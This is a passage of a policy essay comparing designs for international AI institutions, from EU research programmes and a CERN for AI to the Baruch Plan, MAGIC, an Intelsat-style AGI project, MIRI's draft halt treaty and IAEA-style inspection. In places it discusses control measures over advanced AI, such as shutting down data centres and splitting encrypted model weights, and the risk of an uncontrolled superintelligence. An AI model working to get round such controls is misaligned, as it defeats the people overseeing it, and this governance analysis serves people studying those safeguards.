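The Commission's first attempt to keep von der Leyen's promise was RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched in November 2025. RAISE connects existing research centres and will not have a site of its own. Science|Business reported a core budget of €107 million, including grants for doctoral students, laboratory automation and scientific AI models. Another €600 million of research money would go towards "gigafactories", very large clusters of AI chips. Because of how the EU awards grants, many RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Nathan Benaich,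 an investor who spoke at the launch, called the EU's AI investments "perpetually 10-100 times too small".

Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and other companies have since added to it. In October 2026 they made the first pledges under a scheme for donating models, computing time, data and training to researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The scheme is useful to researchers who need computing time, but it does not make Europe less dependent on the companies that provide it.

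The EU has put the hardware and the model into separate programmes. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven gigafactories that should be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Euronews' Spanish edition put the investment at €30 billion. A month earlier the Commission had chosen EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Petryszyn's *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (2026). Together, these programmes might provide much of the blueprint's computing power and one of its models, but not the shared governing board or the quarter reserved for foundational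 research.

Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open between April and June 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit organisation that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years.

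EFAI is closer to a CERN for AI than anything the Commission has built, because a group of states created it for joint research. But it still depends heavily on private money, and its budget is about a thirtieth of the blueprint's. It may also be late. Two days before the launch, an EU envoy warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI should open within that period, but the gigafactories would start running just after it.

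### Would it be too small?

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, gives a sense of the scale. In November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is about $107.7 billion from data centres, or nearly $1.2 billion a day. The table assumes a euro is worth $1.15.

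| Budget | In dollars | Equivalent in Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, all spending over three years (€30–35 billion) | $34.5–40.3 billion | 29–34 days |
| Blueprint, data centres only (€25 billion) | $28.8 billion | 24 days |
| EFAI, initial funding (€1 billion) | $1.2 billion | 1 day |

The blueprint's three-year budget of €25 billion equals about a month of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sells to the entire world, so this compares the laboratory with the whole market rather than with one rival. Spread evenly over three years, the budget would be about 2% of Nvidia's present data-centre sales, making the laboratory a serious customer but far from a dominant one.

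In the same quarter of 2024, shortly after the think tank first proposed its budget, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $30.8 billion. The budget would then have exceeded a full quarter's sales, but two years later it covers about a third of a quarter's sales. If a government takes two years to approve a fixed sum, its planned share of the world's AI hardware may shrink by two-thirds or more.

The laboratory would also have to keep replacing its chips. If chips make up two-thirds of the €25 billion and last four years, this would cost about €4.2 billion a year, roughly three times CERN's annual budget.

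Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer does not always win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly capable models with relatively modest resources, and argue that new training methods have made it easier for newcomers to compete. DeepSeek shows that a smaller laboratory can get close to the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that a public body could stay there, because a public body would hire more slowly and governments would fix its budget years ahead. How much this matters depends on the laboratory's purpose.

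### Three laboratories with one name

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports a CERN for AI but warns that the name leaves most decisions open. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists several of these, including which countries would be members, what companies and states would get for joining, whether the project would start from scratch or build on private industry, and what its goals would be, which largely determines the rest.

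| | Competitive models for members | Safety research | Computing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A few trusted states | As many as possible, including rivals | States with little computing power, and donors |
| Greatest need | Chips and top researchers | Access to the best existing models | Reliable chips, electricity and training |
| Results | Mostly secret or licensed | Mostly published | Owned by the users |
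| Sign of success | Members stop depending on foreign models | Developers adopt the methods | Local researchers use the machines |

A laboratory that builds competitive models resembles Airbus more than CERN. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal for states it calls "bridge powers" to develop AI together, cites both as precedents. European governments backed Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers and did not expect it to publish its designs.

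One objection is that such a laboratory adds a competitor to a race that is already too fast. In Version 2 of the payoffs, holding back was the better choice if the one rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too. If there are two rivals who decide independently, and holding back is better only if both do the same, each must be more than 71% likely to hold back, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

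Petropoulos and colleagues hope instead that a public laboratory with strict safety rules would set an example and start "a race to the top". No such laboratory exists to test this, and companies under commercial pressure could simply ignore the example. A stronger reply is that the founding states could write limits into the laboratory's charter, so that it had to stop at agreed capability thresholds and let outsiders check. That would make it a more predictable competitor, but also a less competitive one if private firms carried on. The objection also sits awkwardly with the complaint about size, since a laboratory too small to matter will hardly speed up the race. (An exclusive project, which alone could build AI beyond an agreed limit, would deal with the competition by forbidding it.)

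Safety research needs a different institution. Its staff could test and analyse existing models without training the largest ones, so a budget of €1 billion would pay for much more research. Rival states could join more easily, because each has a reason to want the other's models to be reliable. Ho and colleagues proposed a laboratory of this kind, the AI Safety Project. Companies might refuse to give it access to their best models, so governments could make access a condition of selling in their markets, although this would work best for large markets such as the EU.

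A safety laboratory should normally publish its findings, since an unpublished safety method protects only the people who know it. Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. The laboratory could handle these as computer security researchers do, by telling the developer privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. This works less well for models with open weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

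A computing-access body would run chips in one or more places, let researchers in poorer countries apply for time on them, and train those researchers to use them. It would not build frontier models. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB200 chips. At that price, €1 billion would buy 12,500, or about 230 for each of Africa's 54 countries. When they wrote, OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. Though 230 chips are far too few to match OpenAI, they would help a university adapt an open model to local languages or test how it fails. The objection about size is therefore much weaker for this kind of body, provided that someone also pays for electricity, maintenance and teachers.

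### The SKA Observatory and the question of where to build

A laboratory shared by many countries can be built outside the richest ones. The SKA Observatory is a treaty organisation, like CERN, with its headquarters at Jodrell Bank in England. It is building an array of 197 radio dishes in the Karoo, a dry and thinly populated region of South Africa, and more than 130,000 small antennas in Western Australia. Seven countries, including South Africa, China, Italy and Britain, signed the treaty in 2019. Construction and the first years of operation should cost about €2 billion.

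South Africa hosts the telescope and also sits on the governing council as a founding member. Its engineers and companies help to build the telescope, and students from South Africa and its African partner countries have trained in radio astronomy through the project. The telescopes' data will go to a network of regional centres around the world, so astronomers can work on it without travelling to the Karoo. A shared AI laboratory could likewise have its offices in one country, its chips in another and users everywhere. That arrangement would suit South Africa's call for African participation in AI research better than the Centre for Future Generations' two levels of membership.

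Besides goodwill, South Africa had a site that was hard to match and engineers who were already building a telescope on it when the project's partners chose a location in 2012. Radio telescopes need places with little radio interference, and the Karoo has few transmitters. South Africa passed a law in 2007 to keep it that way, then built a 64-dish telescope there called MeerKAT, which the larger array will absorb. The partners divided the project between South Africa and Australia.

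An AI data centre gives its host less bargaining power than the SKA does, because it can be built almost anywhere with cheap electricity, cooling and fast connections. South Africa has had years of rolling power cuts, and the United States can restrict exports of the chips a data centre needs. The SKA's timetable would also be a problem, because nearly nine years passed between the choice of sites and the treaty's entry into force in January 2021, about twice the lifetime of an AI chip. States that wanted to copy the model would do better to agree first on the host, its vote and its share of computing time, and to rent existing machines while they negotiated the rest.

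## Should one international project alone build the most advanced AI?

Unlike a shared laboratory, an exclusive project would require states to stop anyone else from building AI beyond an agreed limit. Supporters want this monopoly because they think the most advanced AI is too dangerous to leave to competing companies or states. The United States proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear energy in 1946, and the talks met several of the objections that AI proposals face now.

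### The Baruch Plan

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which grew into the official American plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, starting with uranium and thorium. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, and states and companies would need its licence to run research reactors.

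Baruch argued that a monopoly makes cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who find someone else running one don't have to work out what it is for. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because inspectors who know less than the cheats will miss violations. But a state might seize one of the Authority's plants, which Baruch thought could give that state a bomb within 12 months. The Authority would therefore have to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

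The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's proposed rules on punishment. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties, but Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy.

The two governments also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, according to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Only the United States had any stocks. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium and let inspectors in while its rival still had the bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone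 could check that the Soviet Union was not building some.

The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper story by Peter Kihss in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan failed. The vote shows why Moscow valued that veto, since without it ten countries could outvote two. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

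Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Papers from Stalin's archive show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against monopolies in general, though it is better evidence against a monopoly designed by the only state with the weapon and offered to a rival determined to get it.

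### MAGIC, a monopoly for AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar monopoly for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The plan has five parts.

1. Member states ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium. They require cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, to block larger ones.
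2. Members keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay out or break the rules.
3. The consortium brings leading researchers into one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its computers have no connection to the internet. Staff work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and face prison for leaking secrets.
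4. Researchers begin with models as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to match them with designs that people can understand and limit. They build something more capable only after proving the current design safe. If they cannot prove it, they stop and wait.
5. All members share the benefits. The consortium would start with narrow scientific tools, such as programs for discovering medicines, because sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose AI would come later, if at all.

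OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the ban would have applied to runs a tenth of that size. *Taking control* (2023) likewise pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers could study safety without a competitor catching up.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Safer designs may perform worse, so they think the ban on competitors is necessary. A method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. Broad membership makes the ban more effective but the research harder to keep secret, so many states would join the ban without seeing the research. The proposal does not address political feasibility or the laws needed for enforcement. Nobody can yet prove that a model as capable as GPT-4 is safe, so a consortium that obeyed the proposal's safety rule might spend years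 building nothing more advanced.

*A Narrow Path*, a later plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, makes that delay explicit. In its first phase, countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would follow in the next phase to keep the controls in place.

### Intelsat, a project led by one state

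Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from what the United States might accept. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as its model. The United States had the technology to build the network alone in the 1960s, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that would reach developing countries. Its allies got access to the technology, a share of the returns and a say in decisions. The countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after the US Congress passed the law behind the project, and Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969.

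Each member's voting share depended on its expected use of the satellite system. The founding shares appear in an annex to the treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the annex lists it as 61.0%.

| Founding member | Votes |
|---|---|
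| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten others, all European | 5.7 |

Suppose the United States wanted a particular satellite design for global coverage. It had 61 votes and needed at least 12.5 more. If Canada, Australia and Japan agreed and all of Europe refused, it would gain only 8.5 and the design would fail. Adding Britain, France or West Germany would be enough to pass it. But after 60 days without a decision, the United States needed only 8.5 additional votes, so Canada, Australia and Japan would be enough. Europe could therefore delay the design for two months but not block it. The other members together had 39 votes, so they could never adopt a design that the United States opposed.

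Countries that joined later, including South Africa, could together hold no more than 17%, which kept the American share above half. The allies accepted this partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to design such a project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its permission and under its supervision. Non-members that respected this limit would get cheap access to some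 models and a share of the profits. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to take ordinary decisions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Releasing a model or changing the values trained into it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If countries held all the shares, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes, so it would have to win over almost all the other founders' votes or make up the shortfall with votes from later members.

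Companies could buy some of the remaining shares, but only as non-voting shares. If they bought all 23% that the plan offers to later members, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds threshold without any ally. The only voting check left would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which Forethought's draft treaty text omits.

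The plan reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If every UN member qualified, South Africa would get about 0.065% of the project. A seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1%.

### MIRI's draft treaty, under which nobody builds it yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop everyone, including an international project, from building superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a joint project would not solve the main problem, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human aims. They want a halt until researchers have found and tested a solution, which they expect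 could take decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and further training of a finished model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly the scale of a well-funded university laboratory. People could keep using existing AI models.

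Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, holding ability constant for five years would mean lowering a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. MAGIC has the same problem, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower its limit over time.

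MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council that would govern by consensus and at first include only the United States and China. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change key limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack their facility. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

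Miotti, who helped to write the MAGIC proposal, now also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in June, Miotti calls prohibition the only solution and does not propose a joint laboratory. Miotti argues that governments can enforce a ban while advanced chips still come from a few suppliers and data centres are visible from space, but could lose that ability within years as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in September after the Hugging Face break-in, Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". By then, bills in the United States and Britain sought such a ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

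| Plan | Who may pass the limit | Limit for others | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Authority | Any nuclear activity dangerous to world security | The Authority, with no veto over punishment |
| MAGIC | The consortium | 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states, by rules still to be agreed |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, or members with its permission | 10²⁷ FLOP | Members by weighted vote, with the US holding 52% of shares |
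| MIRI's draft | Nobody, apart from some specialised runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | The US and China, by consensus |

MIRI's draft leaves room for a project similar to MAGIC, since Scher and colleagues list "a globally-monitored AI development project" among possible conditions for ending the halt. They would have researchers solve the safety problem before such a project builds anything more powerful, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would create the project to solve it. The choice depends largely on whether people can learn to control advanced AI by studying weaker models. MIRI's approach is safer if they can. Otherwise, the halt could last indefinitely, and a cautious consortium would have a better chance of ending it.

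### Would a monopoly end the race?

A monopoly would end the race if every state obeyed it, but states that stay out could keep racing. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not agree to include it, and it acknowledges that this could lead to racing or conflict. Its project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner.

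Forethought's reply is that a project with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. Pausing for even a few months at a dangerous moment could be very valuable, and competing companies would find that hard. This is a good argument if the project's leaders use their lead to pause. But to China, a coalition training ever larger models would look like a rival that is racing. In Version 2 of the payoffs described earlier, that would give China a reason to race too.

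Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. By those estimates, including China in the project would delay competitors longer than any other choice about membership, even if it makes secrets harder to keep.

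### Would it concentrate power?

A government that controlled the only superintelligence might be able to dominate every other government, and perhaps its own citizens. Rival companies and states limit one another today, and an exclusive project would remove that check. Forethought accepts that this is a serious disadvantage compared with well-regulated private development, and says its support for an international project is tentative.

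The argument for a single international project is that the alternatives may be worse. A purely American project would have fewer outside checks, while partners in a coalition would each fear being overpowered and would insist on safeguards. Scher and colleagues say that on the present course a private company might build superintelligence first, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. They use this point to argue for a halt, but it also supports a project run by several governments.

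The answer depends largely on whether one developer would gain a monopoly anyway. If a developer with a small lead could use its AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up, an international monopoly with votes and safeguards would be better than one without them. If several developers would otherwise stay within months of each other, the project would create the concentration of power that its safeguards are meant to contain. The six-month gap between the United States and China suggests that competition is still close, but automated research could make even a six-month lead decisive.

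Forethought would back up its voting rules with physical controls. The leaders of every founding state could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These controls would be weaker once the founders had unlocked a model. It could then be running in American data centres, which would hold half of the project's computing power, and the United States might be able to seize it before its partners reacted.

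MIRI's draft also concentrates power, because two governments would decide which research is illegal, monitor the people able to do it and judge whether an attack on a laboratory was justified. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their better reply is that nobody would have a superintelligence to abuse during a halt. Courts and legislatures also have at least some experience restraining inspectors and police.

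### Would rival states trust it?

Under Forethought's voting rules, China would have to accept a monopoly run by the United States and its allies, roughly as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. China could join later and buy shares, but the United States would still control ordinary decisions. The proposal also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

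MIRI's draft gives both China and the United States a veto, which removes the Soviet objection but brings back the problem Baruch wanted to avoid. If the council can confirm a violation only by consensus, either country could apparently block a ruling against itself. The draft compensates by letting each country use its own intelligence services and act on its own. The two strongest members would then be restrained more by deterrence than by a neutral judge.

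The order of steps should be easier to settle than in 1946, because both countries have advanced AI programmes and could stop at the same moment. A halt is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a bomb, because the chips and existing models would remain. MIRI suggests building up to a simultaneous halt with first a joint pledge not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and then joint tests of verification. Agreeing on the order would not settle whether inspectors could detect a secret programme.

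### Theft and single failures

A single project could be easier to protect from theft than several companies, though critics object that it would concentrate the risk in one target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 10% chance a year of losing a model to thieves. The chance that at least one company loses a model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a single project would be safer even if its own chance were 30%. But every spy agency would concentrate on it, every member state would add people who could leak, and the stolen model would be more advanced than anything the thief could build.

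Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that governments can keep large secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. AI is also easier to steal than the nuclear plants in the Baruch Plan, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model rather than just the material inside one plant.

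There is a similar trade-off in guarding against mistakes. If five developers use different safety methods, they are more likely to find one that works, and a flaw in one method need not affect all their models. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, having five developers also increases the chance that one of them builds it. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a compromise of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers would then have a better chance of catching each other's errors, but there would be more sites to guard.

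## How would an international AI agency work?

An international AI agency would set standards for the AI that companies and states build, and check whether they comply. A state would give up less by joining one than by joining an exclusive project, because its own developers could keep building AI. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

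### The bargain behind the IAEA

In 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, governments opened the IAEA, a much weaker body than the monopoly he had proposed. It inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and other members promise to share it. The five states that had tested a bomb by 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and do not have to accept safeguards, although each lets the IAEA into some civilian plants.

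For everyone else, the process runs as follows.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and plants.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. They want to notice if 25 kilograms of uranium-235 goes missing from highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb.
3. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation or wider access.
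4. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council.
5. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Those members are the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

The last step, referral to the UN Security Council, is the weakest. North Korea refused a special inspection in early 1993, and the IAEA Board referred it to the Council that April. The Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls such referrals contentious and slow, though some have ended in military action.

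### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and by September 1991 engineers had melted down the uranium cores. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in October it sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and plants. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the inventory did not mention the bombs. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argues that the treaty does not apply retroactively, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended.

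IAEA members asked the inspectors to check whether the inventory was complete. This is harder than checking whether it is correct, because inspectors can weigh the uranium a state declares but have to infer whether it has hidden any. So the inspectors reconstructed the history of the plants. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, about 0.7% of which is uranium-235, into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder called tails. The uranium-235 that goes in should equal the amount in the product, the tails and any losses. A shortfall could mean somebody has hidden some of the product.

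The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants. Managers had regarded the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, as almost worthless and had not measured them carefully. If a plant's figure for the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of tails is wrong by 0.025 percentage points, its accounts are off by 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one bomb.

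The inspectors also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. South Africa at first offered only the plant's operating records. The inspectors asked for more and received accounts, figures for electricity use since 1980 and a history of material flows. Safeguards rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. One participant calls their survival "extremely fortunate" in *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, part of a training series from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

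In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. They had not discovered the weapons programme, although they had visited its test site. Acting on information, they asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated-metal building there. Officials told them the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated-iron shed over one of its two test shafts. The inspectors correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear test, but they had apparently been inside this shed without learning about the shaft beneath it.

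De Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine what remained. *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article on verification in South Africa, describes how the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the work that followed. Inspectors traced the weapons-grade uranium that the state's Atomic Energy Corporation had made and sent to Armscor, the state arms company, and concluded that all of it had been returned. They matched numbers on surviving bomb parts with the log books. After they studied thousands of operating records, the pilot plant's discrepancy shrank to a level that normal measurement error could explain. By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections.

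The inspectors' evidence was incomplete. South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before De Klerk's announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, or how engineers took the first device apart. Officials also withheld shipping papers that would have identified foreign suppliers. The inspectors therefore wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent.

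The inspectors' conclusion depended heavily on South Africa's cooperation. The government wanted them to believe its account and opened every site they asked to see, including places they chose themselves. Even so, the inspectors learned of the bombs from the president. The case is good evidence that inspectors can confirm a truthful account, but little evidence that they can expose a false one. Stumpf contrasts South Africa's openness with Iraq and North Korea, where special inspections became confrontational.

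PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the Additional Protocol to these three cases. This agreement, which South Africa has accepted, gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. South Africa still stores highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA monitors remotely around the clock and through unplanned visits, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly. The easiest lesson to apply to AI is that an agreement could require developers to keep training logs and records of chip purchases for decades, so that inspectors would not have to depend on records surviving by chance.

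### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees a treaty that came into force in 1997. Unlike the NPT, the treaty exempts nobody, so the United States and Russia had to destroy their chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors routinely visit the sites that members declare, including commercial chemical plants.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, has to agree before it can refer a case.

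The accused state must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. It can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, switching off computers or limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must then try to prove its compliance in some other way. Managed access could reassure AI developers who fear that inspectors will steal their methods.

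No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The 108-hour timetable is also too slow for AI. Chemical weapons leave residues in pipes and soil, but a developer could delete a model or move it abroad in far less time. A challenge inspection for AI would need records that the developer could not alter after the accusation.

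### Proposals for an AI agency

In 2018, the lawyer Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith made an early proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), their revised version, discusses how binding the organization's rules should be. They call law "hard" when it is precise, creates an obligation, and gives a third party power to interpret and enforce it. AI seems to need hard law eventually, because violations are difficult to detect and the rewards for cheating are large. But states guard their secrets, disagree about what to regulate, and know little about where the technology is going.

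Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore recommend starting with an informal organisation in a neutral country. It would publish guidelines and voluntary standards, and could gain stronger powers once states agreed on more. By 2020 they also thought an existing organisation might take on the job. Governments have since put much of this informal stage in place, through summits and the network of testing institutes, but have not progressed to binding powers.

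Gary Marcus suggested a CERN for AI in 2017. In April 2023, he and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, called in The Economist for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" supported by governments, large companies and non-profit groups, according to The Decoder. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected that such a body could watch how people use AI and punish uses it disliked. This objection is serious for an agency that polices everyday use, but weaker for one that inspects only the largest training runs.

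Marcus recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman privately expressed support for an international agency just before a US Senate hearing in May 2023, then repeated it to the senators. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure a model. Tracking the use of chips and electricity would help it find large projects. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

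This answers much of the free-speech objection. But OpenAI did not say who would set the threshold or what would happen to a state that refused inspectors. It also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. An authority that had to find every project above the threshold would need much of the same surveillance.

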